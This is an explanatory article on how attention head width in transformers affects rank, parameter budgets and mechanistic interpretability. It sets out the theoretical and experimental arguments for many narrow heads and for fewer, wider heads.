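# Attention head dimension and the interpretability of transformers

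## What the width of an attention head determines

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Units called attention heads move information between tokens. Each head works in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, called its head dimension or width. Designers choose this number before training, along with the number of heads in each layer and the length of the vectors that all the heads share.

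Engineers mostly choose these numbers for speed and accuracy, but the numbers may also affect how easily people can work out what a trained model does internally. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do this by reverse-engineering the computations inside neural networks. One practical reason for this work, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

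### The residual stream and a single head

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token position. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned list of numbers that represents the token), and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Its length is the residual width, d_model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and, at any depth, is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. A standard layer has an attention part, which is the only part that carries information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately.

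Take one head, of width d_head, at position i. Write x_i for the residual stream there, and x_j for the stream at any position open to the head, which in a language model means i itself or an earlier one. The computation runs as follows:

1. The head multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and each x_j by a second matrix W_K to get a key. Queries and keys have d_head numbers each.
2. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by √d_head, gives a score for each position.
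3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern.
4. A third matrix, W_V, turns each x_j into a value, again d_head numbers long, and the head averages the values using the weights.
5. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps that average back up to d_model numbers, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

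Width already matters at step 2. In *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) observed that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. Without dividing by √d_head, wider heads would tend to produce larger scores. They suspected that these scores would make the softmax gradients used in learning almost vanish.

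All the heads in a layer run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer's output as one large matrix applied to the heads' concatenated results. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head and adding up the heads' separate outputs gives the same result. This is a large part of why researchers treat the head as a unit, since they can delete one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer.

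### Why head dimension limits rank

Queries, keys and values are intermediate quantities, and a little algebra removes them. Putting step 1 into step 2 gives

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_head

so a single d_model × d_model matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which tokens attend to which. Steps 4 and 5 combine in the same way into W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what information moves once the attention pattern is in place. Researchers call these two halves of a head the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and they can study each without the other.

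W_OV and W_QK are both d_model × d_model matrices, but each has rank at most d_head, which is much smaller than d_model. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can use. W_V maps d_model numbers to d_head numbers, and W_O computes the head's output from those alone, so the output is always a combination of the d_head columns of W_O. The same limit applies to W_QK because each score, before scaling, is a sum of d_head products, each of which multiplies one number computed from x_i by one number computed from x_j.

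In a head of width 1, the score is a single product, a_i × b_j, so the available positions rank in the same order for every token with a positive a and in exactly the reverse order for every token with a negative a. Each further dimension adds another product to the score and loosens this constraint. In a small real model with d_model = 768 and d_head = 64, W_OV has 589,824 entries but is built from only 98,304 learned numbers. The 768-dimensional residual stream can vary along at least 704 independent directions without changing the head's values. Training may well produce a head that uses fewer directions than its width allows.

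### The parameter budget and the usual rule

Each head has four matrices with d_model × d_head entries apiece, so a layer with h heads has

attention parameters = 4 × d_model × h × d_head

if one ignores small terms such as biases. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use the same count, with h × d_head treated as a single quantity. Only that product enters the formula, which means that a designer can trade head count against head width at no cost in parameters.

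The usual way to fix the trade is the rule d_head = d_model / h. Vaswani and colleagues used it in their original model, which split a residual width of 512 into 8 heads of 64, and they noted that the total computation stays close to that of one head at full width. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 heads per layer and a residual width of 768, according to the list of models in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024). The rule makes each head 64 wide. Cutting the heads to a quarter of that width and quadrupling their number leaves the budget untouched:

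12 heads of width 64: 4 × 768 × 12 × 64 = 2,359,296 parameters per layer

48 heads of width 16: 4 × 768 × 48 × 16 = 2,359,296 parameters per layer

The two layers still differ in what they can compute. The layer with 48 heads can form 48 separate attention patterns for each token, while the other forms 12, but each of the 48 patterns comes from a QK matrix of rank at most 16. Four heads of width 16 could replace one head of width 64 if all four formed the same pattern, but each would have to form it with a quarter of the dimensions. The wide head cannot replace four narrow heads that attend to different positions, because it has only one softmax and so forms only one pattern for each token.

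The equations don't require the rule, because W_O maps the head's result back to d_model numbers whatever the head's width. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) writes out multi-head attention with head count, model width and key width as separate sizes. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, call the rule a "de facto standard heuristic". Some released models depart from it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 64 query heads of width 64, or 4,096 dimensions in total, for a residual stream of only 2,880.

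Designers of large models often keep head width fixed and add heads as the model grows. *QiMeng-Attention* (2025) lists a width of 128 for Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which have 32, 64 and 128 query heads respectively. A head's width is usually 1/h of the residual width, where h is the number of query heads, so a head in the largest of these models is twice as wide as one in GPT-2 small but takes up a much smaller fraction of the residual width. "Narrow" can therefore mean narrow in absolute terms or relative to d_model, and a head can be one without being the other.

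Most current language models also use grouped-query attention, as *HydraHead* (2026) notes. In this scheme, introduced in *GQA* (2023), the query heads in a layer are divided into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and one set of values. Each head keeps its own queries and output matrix, so it still forms its own attention pattern. Sharing reduces both the number of keys and values held in memory and the number of parameters. Adding the output matrices to the query, key and value count in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives 2 × d_model × d_head × (h + h_kv) parameters per layer, where h_kv is the number of key-value heads. The gpt-oss models have 8 key-value heads for their 64 query heads, which reduces each attention layer from about 47 million parameters to about 27 million. The rank limit on each head is unchanged, but heads in the same group read their values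 from the same subspace of the residual stream, which makes them less independent than heads in the original design.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic heads

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is plural" or "this text is computer code". Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. The model stores the feature by adding a multiple of that direction to an activation vector, and a later part of the model reads it with a dot product.

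A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to see how they handle more features than they have dimensions. When many features were active at once, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active, the networks stored extra ones by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Interference is the error that one feature then causes in the reading of another.

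The simplest example is three equally important features in two dimensions. The best arrangement spaces their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose only feature A is active, at strength 1. Reading A gives 1, and reading B or C gives −0.5. A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this interference completely. Now suppose A and B are both active at strength 1. Each reads as 0.5, because each subtracts 0.5 from the other. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without harm as long as they seldom occur together.

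In these toy networks, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features that the network learned, so the number of features per dimension depended on how sparse the features were and hardly at all on the number of dimensions. If attention heads behaved the same way, a narrower head would hold fewer features without packing them any less tightly. They may not, since the toy networks had no attention. Superposition in large language models is also still a hypothesis since, as Barez and colleagues point out, neurons can respond to several unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

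A polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs, which it can do without superposition. For example, a head of width 64 could do eight jobs with eight dimensions for each and no overlap. Narrowing it might remove some of the jobs without changing how features are packed. Sharing a head between jobs can also cause errors by itself. Elhage and colleagues found examples in one-layer models. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head attends to "keep" in both phrases, so its OV circuit receives the same input and adds the same output each time. A second head could fix this, but extra width would not.

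To look for features in superposition, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the model's activations. The first half of an SAE takes an activation vector of, say, 768 numbers and computes strengths for thousands of candidate features, nearly all of them zero. The second half multiplies each non-zero strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training pushes the sum to match the original vector while keeping the number of active features, called L0, small. The result is a dictionary of directions, many of which correspond to one recognisable thing. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may play no causal part in the model, and that the method can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so a successful SAE does not prove that a head held features in superposition.

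### What "more interpretable" can mean

It is hard to assess whether narrow or wide heads make a model more interpretable without specifying the kind of interpretability. At least four kinds are relevant, and a design can improve one while making another worse.

The most natural reading is that each head has one job, which someone inspecting the head can identify and name. The converse is that each job belongs to one head, so removing the head removes the behaviour. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews evidence, most of it from 2019 onwards, that these two properties do not always occur together. Researchers have found heads with clear specialities, such as linking verbs to their objects, but have also found that they could remove most heads with little loss of performance. Two heads may each have only one job but share the same one,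 in which case deleting either changes little and deleting both does damage. Functions can also spread across several heads that each take part in several functions, which researchers call attention superposition.

Head width also affects the size of circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour, and a smaller one is easier to check by hand. Splitting a head that does several jobs into four that each do one may make a circuit easier to check, or it may only add three more parts. The connections in a circuit matter as much as its parts. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that arise from overlap between features, which they consider a central obstacle to getting from explaining one example to explaining the whole model.

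Finally, some people mean distinct attention patterns, such as always attending to the previous token or to the matching bracket. Patterns are the easiest of the four to collect but the least reliable, because a pattern can look sensible to a person without showing what effect the head has. Kadem and Zheng recount experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the model's predictions, and others in which heads with high attention weights mattered very little.

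People who want attention that others can analyze and check have argued for four approaches. Some would use many narrow heads, extending Vaswani and colleagues' argument that a single head has to average over information that several heads could keep separate. Others would use fewer, wider heads because, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues argue, a head whose rank is too low cannot form every pattern a task may need. A third view is that the head is the wrong unit at any width. This view draws on work such as a toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, in which a few heads learn to represent a larger number of attention functions. A fourth approach leaves head width alone and restricts connections by training models in which most weights are zero.

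## The case for many narrow heads

Vaswani and colleagues wanted several heads so that a token could attend to several positions at once. That reason doesn't apply when each token needs to attend to only one other, but *On the Capacity of Self-Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives one that does. A model has far more tokens to represent than its residual stream has dimensions, so the tokens' representations overlap, and a head that handles fewer tokens picks up less interference. Splitting a fixed total head dimension among many small heads can therefore let a layer represent more relations between tokens.

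### A task for counting relations

Adler's task starts with m tokens and a fixed list of ordered pairs, such as France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo. The pairs form a directed graph with m vertices and m′ edges. The layer receives a context, which can be any selection of the tokens, and must find every listed pair whose members are both present. Given France, Tokyo and Paris, it should report only France → Paris. The same weights must work for every context.

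The layer is a simplified attention layer with queries and keys but no values or softmax. Each head scores every ordered pair of tokens in the context, and the layer reports a pair if its highest score across heads exceeds a fixed threshold. Other tokens in the context don't affect the result for a pair, so weights that classify every pair in the vocabulary correctly will work for contexts of any length.

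The budget is the total key dimension, D_K = h × d_k, where d_k is the width of each head's keys (d_head in a standard layer). Adler chose this measure because the parameter count and the main compute requirements depend almost entirely on this product.

A counting argument gives the smallest budget that could work. The weights have to specify which graph the layer should recognise. There are m(m − 1) possible pairs, and the logarithm of the number of ways to choose m′ of them is roughly m′ log(m²/m′). The query and key matrices contain 2 × d_model × D_K numbers between them. If every score must clear the threshold by a fixed margin, tiny changes to the weights make no difference, so each number can carry only a limited amount of information. It follows that

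D_K ≥ c × (m′ / d_model) × log(m² / m′)

where the constant c depends on the margin. Suppose that each of 256 tokens has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one token, an arrangement called a permutation. Specifying one takes about 1,684 bits. With d_model = 32 and D_K = 64, the layer has 4,096 numbers in which to store it, or about 0.4 bits per number.

The reason to prefer narrow heads comes from the method Adler uses to build a layer that meets this bound, not from the bound itself, which does not include the number of heads.

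### How the construction works

A permutation π assigns each of m tokens i a target π(i). If d_model were as large as m, each token could have its own dimension, and one head would be enough. With a smaller d_model, each token can instead have a random signature of d_k numbers, each +1 or −1. The token's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. The dot product of a query with the correct key is d_k, because the two signatures match. With any other key, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a dot product around √d_k in size. At width 64, a true pair scores 64 and a false one typically scores within about 8 of zero. A width proportional to log m is enough to keep all of the roughly m² pairs on the correct side of a threshold.

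With fewer dimensions than tokens, the head can no longer read off exactly which token it has received. Adler assumes that the embeddings are random vectors of length 1, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the incoming embedding with each of the m embeddings. The result is 1 for the token itself and about ±1/√d_model for every other token. These small unwanted values are called leakage.
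2. Divide the m sources into blocks of d_model tokens, and assign one head to each block, which makes m/d_model heads.
3. In each head, build the query by adding up the signatures of the targets of that head's sources, each weighted by the value from step 1. Build the key from the signatures of that head's targets in the same way, and ignore all other tokens.
4. Take the highest score across heads and compare it with d_k/2.

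Steps 1 and 3 are both linear, so they combine into the ordinary matrices W_Q and W_K, and the head never computes the m dot products explicitly.

If d_model is at least some constant times log m, then with high probability every true pair exceeds the threshold in its own head and every false pair stays below it in every head. Each head needs a width proportional to log m, so D_K is proportional to (m/d_model) log m, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. When tokens have several targets, each head handles up to d_model edges, no two of which share a source or a target. The number of heads is then about m′/d_model, as long as no token has far more relations than the average.

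### Why noise grows with block size

Let B be the number of sources that one head serves. The query contains the signature it should contain, plus about B unwanted signatures with weights of about ±1/√d_model. In any one coordinate the unwanted terms have random signs, so their sum grows like a random walk, to about √(B/d_model). The key has an unwanted part of the same size. When the head multiplies query by key, the two unwanted parts contribute about B/d_model in each coordinate, again with random signs, and adding up d_k coordinates gives (B/d_model) × √d_k. The worst case over all the pairs is larger by a factor of about √log m, so

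noise ≈ (B / d_model) × √(d_k log m)

A true pair scores about d_k. To keep the noise below a fixed fraction of that, the head needs

d_k ≥ c × (B / d_model)² × log m

for another constant c. If one head serves every token, B = m and the whole budget is that head's width:

one head: D_K of order (m / d_model)² × log m

If m/d_model heads each serve d_model tokens, the squared term becomes 1:

many heads: D_K of order (m / d_model) × log m

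The single head therefore needs a budget m/d_model times as large. With m = 256 and d_model = 32, the dot product of two different embeddings is typically about ±0.18. One head has a typical noise of 8 × √d_k, and must be 1,024 wide before this falls to a quarter of the signal. With eight heads the typical noise in each is only √d_k, so a width of 16 is enough, or 128 dimensions in total. (Both figures leave out the factor for the worst case.)

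The same formulas limit how far narrowing a head helps. Two random signatures overlap by about √d_k even without leakage, and this overlap doesn't shrink with the block. Once B has fallen to about d_model, the overlap is as large as the leakage noise. Each head still needs a width proportional to log m, so halving the blocks again would double the number of heads without making them narrower. The argument supports using heads of a particular narrow width, and the rank problem that Bhojanapalli and colleagues raised is another reason not to go below it.

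The best block size also depends on the embeddings. For sparse embeddings made of zeros and ones, Adler has to shrink the blocks by a factor of log m to control leakage, which raises the number of heads and the total budget by the same factor.

### What trained layers do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them, or might find better ones. Adler trained the simplified layer on permutations of 64 to 512 tokens, with residual widths of 16, 32 and 64. For each combination, Adler tested between 1 and 64 heads and a range of budgets. The embeddings were random and frozen, and each context contained 16 tokens. A configuration passed if its F1 score, which penalises both missed pairs and false ones, averaged at least 0.99 over ten training runs.

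Accuracy rose abruptly from poor to nearly perfect within a narrow range of D_K. The smallest budgets that passed fitted the line

D_K ≈ 1.19 × m log₂ m / d_model

with an R² of 0.944. Three of the points had a residual width of 16 and more than 64 tokens, which makes d_model too small relative to log m for the theory to apply. Without them the constant fell to 0.966 and R² rose to 0.992. The logarithm has to be base 2 for the line to agree with the head widths Adler lists.

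For m = 256 and d_model = 32, the expression m log₂ m / d_model is 256 × 8 / 32 = 64, so the two fits predict budgets of about 76 and 62. The best head width was 16. Adler tried only powers of two for the number of heads, so the layer that passed probably had four heads of width 16, for a total of 64 dimensions.

The best number of heads rose with m/d_model, roughly as 1.65 × m/d_model − 6.64, though this fit was looser (R² = 0.824). The fit predicts about 7 heads at 8 tokens per dimension, 20 at 16 and 46 at 32. It predicts less than one head at 4 tokens per dimension, which suggests that splitting helps little when compression is mild. The widths of the best heads ranged from 5 to 24. Adler gives their median as 11, but the twelve listed values have a median of 8 and a mean of about 11.

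Further runs kept m/d_model at 8 and increased m from 128 to 4,096. Above about m = 512, the required budget grew only slowly, consistent with a log m term. Doubling the context to 32 tokens also made little difference, especially if the layer had trained on contexts of that length.

Adler also tried denser graphs, with 128 tokens, d_model = 32 and up to 16 targets per token in the fitted results. The required budget scaled with the number of relations rather than the number of tokens, at about 0.46 × m′ log₂ m / d_model, and the best number of heads also rose with density. The constant is less than half the earlier one. With one target per token, this formula would predict a budget of 13, but the best layer for that case in the main experiment had heads 21 wide. The proportionality therefore looks more reliable than either constant.

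These layers omit much of a transformer. Adler later expanded the paper as *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* and added tests closer to the real architecture. The advantage of several heads persisted with softmax, with a value channel that had to move information to the right place, and in a full transformer block trained on frozen GPT-2 embeddings. The GPT-2 test is the most informative because the proofs assume random embeddings, and trained embeddings might be arranged quite differently.

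Softmax may itself make narrow heads more practical. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, treat attention as a memory in which a query retrieves the value stored under a matching key. For N stored pairs with random keys, they estimate the ratio of noise to signal, measured in squared size, as

without the exponential: N / d_k

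with the exponential used in softmax: N / exp(2(√d_k − 1))

The exponential magnifies the gap between a matching key and the rest, so the width needed grows with the square of log N instead of with N. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this lets softmax attention use more, narrower heads, and report that a preliminary experiment supports the idea. In their formula, narrowing a head still makes retrieval worse. For 1,000 stored pairs, the ratio is below 0.001 at width 64 but about 2.5 at width 16.

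Adler's first fit implies that one layer of GPT-2 small, where d_model and D_K are both 768, could hold a permutation of about 33,000 tokens, or 43 tokens per dimension. The construction would use 43 heads of width 18 for this, and the fitted line for trained layers gives about 64 heads of width 12. Both are much closer to the layer of 48 heads of width 16 described earlier than to GPT-2 small's 12 heads of width 64. These rough estimates extrapolate well beyond the experiments and assume that the layer's function is to store an arbitrary list of pairs.

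### Whether one wide head really needs more

Adler points out that the large single-head budget applies only to heads built on this template, and is not a lower bound on all single heads. Other work suggests that a better design exists. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) considers a matrix that must map each of N random input vectors to the correct vector in a set of random outputs, where the highest-scoring output counts as the answer. The paper proves that a matrix of rank r can store about r × d_model such pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

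A head's QK matrix matches sources to targets in a very similar way. If the result carries over, one head of width about m/d_model, times logarithmic factors, could store a whole permutation as long as that width stays below d_model. This is the same order as the budget for many heads. It is an inference because the theorem assumes separate random vectors for inputs and outputs and defines a match by the highest score instead of a threshold.

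The two designs require different widths because leakage enters one more often than the other. In Adler's template, the query and the key both contain unwanted signatures, and multiplying them produces the factor B/d_model. In the low-rank matrix of Nichani and colleagues, one side is a random projection of the token's own embedding and contains no leakage, so the noise grows only with √(B/d_model). The required width therefore grows with B/d_model instead of (B/d_model)².

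A head also gains nothing from being wider than the residual stream. In the example with 256 tokens, the template's inefficient design uses one head of width 1,024. W_QK is still a 32 × 32 matrix, so a head of width 32 could produce exactly the same scores.

This cap also complicates the experiments. Adler reports that a single head failed to pass at any budget tried with 256 tokens and d_model = 32, or with 512 tokens and d_model = 64. The first fit predicts budgets of about 76 and 86 for these cases, both larger than d_model. A single head can't use a budget that large, but several heads can, because the layer takes the maximum of their separate scores. A designer choosing between head widths of 16 and 64 for an ordinary language model doesn't face this limit.

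However, the cap can't explain everything. With 4,096 tokens and d_model = 512, the predicted budget is only about 114, yet the best number of heads still followed m/d_model. Training seems to work better with several heads even where one would in principle be enough, perhaps because the weights are easier to find.

How much the split matters may also depend on the task. Nichani and colleagues also study a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and produce the right answer. They prove that attention alone can get every fact right if d_model is large enough and h × d_head is at least about the number of subjects plus the number of relations, again ignoring logarithms. The second condition depends only on the product of head count and width, so 12 heads of width 64 meet it exactly when 48 heads of width 16 do.

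### From capacity to interpretability

If a trained model followed Adler's construction, each relation would belong to exactly one head, but a head would not have a single job, because it would serve d_model relations. The proof works for any division of the sources into blocks, so in a model as wide as GPT-2 small, a head could hold 768 pairs with nothing in common, while the pairs that link countries to their capitals could be scattered over dozens of heads. A designer could group related pairs by hand, but training for capacity does not reward this.

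Each head can store a single pair, but this uses the budget inefficiently. A head of width 1 can recognise France → Paris if its query is the dot product of the incoming embedding with the embedding of France, and its key is the dot product with the embedding of Paris. The score is 1 for the right pair and smaller for the others. For 256 tokens, this takes 256 heads and a total key dimension of 256, compared with about 76 from the fit. In the GPT-2 example, it would take 33,000 heads and 43 times the budget. The division that stores the most relations is therefore very different from the easiest one to interpret.

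Splitting a layer into narrower heads also doesn't reduce packing. In the layer with four heads of width 16, each head would serve 64 of the 256 sources, or four per key dimension, which is the same density as in the whole layer. More heads reduce the interference with each relation, which can make the same relations cleaner or leave room for more of them. If training pushes a model to use all its capacity, several narrow heads could end up with more relations per dimension than one wide head with the same total budget.

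Zhong and colleagues propose a hypothesis that also counts against narrow heads. They suggest that memories with less precise retrieval tend to store several unrelated facts under the same keys, while precise ones keep facts apart. As evidence they cite an Anthropic experiment that replaced the activation function in a model's MLPs with a more selective one. The neurons then responded to fewer unrelated things, but the model did worse on a test of factual knowledge. By the formula Zhong and colleagues use, a narrower head retrieves less precisely, and they mention that splitting attention into heads might increase superposition. OpenAI researchers, however, have remarked that small heads look more monosemantic (each seems to do one thing), the opposite of what this hypothesis would suggest.

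Adler's theory also treats relations as an arbitrary list, while many of the functions researchers have found in real heads follow a rule. For example, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token covers every token in the vocabulary, but it can do this by comparing random projections of the embeddings, for which a width proportional to log m is enough. Splitting this function among m/d_model heads, as Adler's construction would, is unnecessary and makes it harder to recognise.

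Training can spread a rule over several heads even in a very small model. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) studies induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The researchers trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer on a task that requires induction. One head in the first layer did most of the attending to the previous token, but the heads in the second layer shared the induction step. The researchers attribute the difficulty of telling which head does what to the redundancy of having several heads, and a design with narrow heads has more of them.

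## The case for fewer, wider heads

Because its rank is limited, a head of width d_head can compare tokens along at most d_head directions. If a function depends on more directions than that, no single head of that width can perform it, so in a layer of narrow heads the function must be split across several heads or left out. Wider heads can perform more of these functions individually, but with a fixed parameter budget, widening the heads means having fewer of them.

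Most researchers who make this case argue about expressive power, meaning which functions a layer can compute with the best possible weights. Turning their results into a claim about interpretability also requires inferring that training would put the function in a single head if that head were wide enough, and that people would understand that head more easily than a group of narrow heads computing the same function.

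### Which attention patterns a head can produce

Bhojanapalli and colleagues considered one head and one sequence of n tokens. Choose any attention pattern for the sequence, as long as every weight is positive. Their Theorem 1 guarantees that a head of width n or more can produce exactly this pattern, provided that no token's vector is a combination of the others. The proof constructs the weights:

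1. Because the token vectors are independent, some matrix turns the first token's vector into (1, 0, 0, …), the second's into (0, 1, 0, …), and so on.
2. A head that starts with this matrix can give every pair of tokens its own score, because the product of two n × n matrices can be any n × n table.
3. Set each score to the logarithm of the desired weight, after allowing for the division by √d_head. The softmax exponentiates the scores and returns the desired weights.

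If a head's width is less than n, there are tokens and attention patterns for which no query and key matrices can produce the pattern. Bhojanapalli and colleagues give an example with width 1 and two tokens, whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 0. The query and key matrices are also single numbers, with product w, so the score between two tokens is w times the product of their vectors. The first token's score with itself is w, and every other score is 0. Both of the second token's scores are 0, so it gives each token a weight of 0.5 whatever w is, and it can't, for example, put 0.75 on the first token and 0.25 on itself.

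This example depends on the residual stream being one-dimensional and the second token's vector being zero, as well as on the width of the head. If the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, a head of width 1 can produce the pattern. It gives the tokens keys of 1 and 0 and the second token a query of log 3, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 1.

Three tokens show the effect of width alone. Since a head of width 1 can only rank their keys in one order or its reverse, no token can attend mainly to the one whose key lies in the middle. In general, a width of n − 1 is enough for every pattern over n independent tokens, and some patterns need all of it. (The theorem's n falls by one because adding the same constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change its weights.)

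By this standard, every head in a current language model is too narrow, since heads are typically 64 or 128 wide and the models process thousands of tokens. But the standard is not very realistic because, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem covers a single sequence, whereas a trained head uses the same weights for every text.

"Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models" recommends setting head width to the sequence length. It links the rank limit to a drop in the accuracy of BERT, a Google language model, once the width of its heads fell below the length of most of its training sequences. It recommends choosing the number of heads separately and saving parameters by shrinking the residual stream, so it supports wider heads but not necessarily fewer.

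### Sparse patterns

Some researchers have trained models with sparse attention, in which most weights are zero, partly to make the attention patterns easier to interpret. Bhojanapalli and colleagues expect wider heads to learn such patterns more easily, because a narrow head's limited rank prevents it from expressing all of them.

The three-token example is one of the patterns they have in mind, if each token should attend only to itself. However, a width of 2 is enough for this with any number of independent tokens. If the keys are spaced evenly around a circle and each token's query points at its own key, that key always has the largest dot product, so long enough queries will put nearly all the weight on it. The difficulty is precision, because with 1,000 keys of length 1, the correct key's dot product is larger than its neighbours' by only 0.00002 times the length of the query. A score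 gap of 5 therefore requires a query about 250,000 long. Extra dimensions help by letting the keys lie further apart.

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved that the width needed for sparse patterns grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Their proof assumes that each token attends to at most k others and receives attention from at most k, which excludes a head in which every token attends to the first one. The width also grows with k², and the constants are large. For 1,000 tokens with one target each, and unwanted weights below a tenth of the wanted one, their formula gives a width of about 4,700, so the guarantee is useful only for much longer sequences, though they also fitted a logarithmic curve to simulations with 512 to 3,072 tokens.

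In their theorems, Bhojanapalli and colleagues choose the weights to suit one input, while Likhosherstov and colleagues fix the weights and choose an input to suit each attention pattern. Neither can be chosen freely in a language model, because training fixes the weights and the text largely determines the inputs.

### Nearest-neighbour lookup

A stronger argument for width would be a useful function that one wide head can perform but many narrow heads can't. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna found one in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024). The input is a list of target points and one source point, all vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and the output is the target closest to the source. Amsel and colleagues compare the task to semantic search, which retrieves the entry that best matches a query.

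One head of width d can do this for a list of any length. For vectors of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 (x · y)

so the nearest target is the one with the largest dot product with the source. If W_QK is a large multiple of the identity matrix, the scores are these dot products scaled up, and the softmax puts almost all its weight on the largest. W_OV is also the identity, so the head copies out the winning target.

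A head of width r compares the points along only r directions. Suppose d = 64, r = 16 and there are two targets, all with random directions. Even the best such head selects the correct target only about two-thirds of the time, because the other 48 directions contribute more to the answer than its own 16. Four of these heads could cover all 64 directions, but each would apply its softmax before the layer added up their outputs. If three selected one target and one selected the other, the layer would output a mixture of the two. A single head of width 64 avoids this by adding up the evidence from all 64 directions before its softmax.

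Amsel and colleagues proved that many more narrow heads don't solve the problem cheaply. To reach an average squared error of ε, a layer needs a number of heads of order

(d / r)^(1/ε)

With two targets at right angles, simply averaging them gives an error of 0.5, so only values below that are interesting. For d = 64 and r = 16, ignoring constants:

ε = 0.25: 4⁴ = 256 heads

ε = 0.1: 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 heads

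Four heads of this width already use the same budget as the single wide head that solves the task.

The full statement divides d/r by about 5.4 or more before raising it to a power, so for a ratio of 4 it does not rule out any number of heads. It applies to heads much narrower than the input. A separate bound covers very small errors, and for d = 64 and r = 16 it requires about 8,000 heads times an unspecified constant. That bound also becomes trivial at d = 64 when heads are half as wide as the input. Both bounds are otherwise general, since they hold for any rule a head uses to calculate its weights from its r-dimensional view of the targets.

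The result is more extreme for a biased version of the task, in which each target has a fixed offset that the layer adds to its squared distance before choosing the smallest total. One full-width head with a bias term can still compute the answer exactly. With narrower heads, either the number of heads or the size of their output weights must grow exponentially with d − r. This is true even of heads 99% as wide as the input, if d is large enough. The bound assumes a very strict accuracy requirement, a relative error of about 1/d⁴.

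### Adding a second layer

Adding depth partly overcomes these limits. A random head of width 1 chooses the correct one of two targets slightly more than half the time (about 53% for d = 64). Amsel and colleagues put many such heads in a first layer and treat each head's choice as a vote. They label each target so that the sum of the heads' outputs records how many votes each label received. A second layer then finds the label with more votes and retrieves its target.

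The number of heads this takes grows like d³/ε², which is polynomial but still about 26 million for d = 64 and ε = 0.1, ignoring the constant. The construction also handles only two targets. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that depth cannot make up for low rank: no transformer of fixed size with heads narrower than d can perform the lookup for lists of every length, however many layers it has.

The voting construction is the clearest example of a function spread over many heads. Each head's vote is barely better than chance, so examining the heads one at a time would give little reason to suspect that the layer performs a lookup, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. These are inferences from a construction, and trained models may not use anything like it.

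### What trained models learned

Amsel and colleagues also trained standard transformers with d = 64 and 16 points. For each point, the model had to return the farthest point, because the nearest would have been the point itself. Among one-layer models, only those with full-width heads learned the task accurately. Even 128 heads of width 32 failed, although their combined width was 64 times that of a single full-width head. Adding layers narrowed the gap but did not close it. In two-layer models, narrow heads became less accurate as the number of points grew, while full-width heads remained accurate.

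The published version of the paper, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, adds a warning that using more heads can severely reduce accuracy on tasks like this one, because the usual rule for head width makes heads narrower as their number increases.

The learned weights provide some direct evidence about interpretability. In one-layer models with full-width heads, W_QK was almost exactly the identity matrix times a large negative number, which is the ideal solution for finding the farthest point, so someone could work out what the head does from this one matrix. But the same was true in models with up to 64 full-width heads, where every head did the same clear job. Deeper models with several full-width heads seemed to learn "some other, less interpretable strategy". Those heads were already as wide as possible, so this result supports using fewer heads more than using wider ones.

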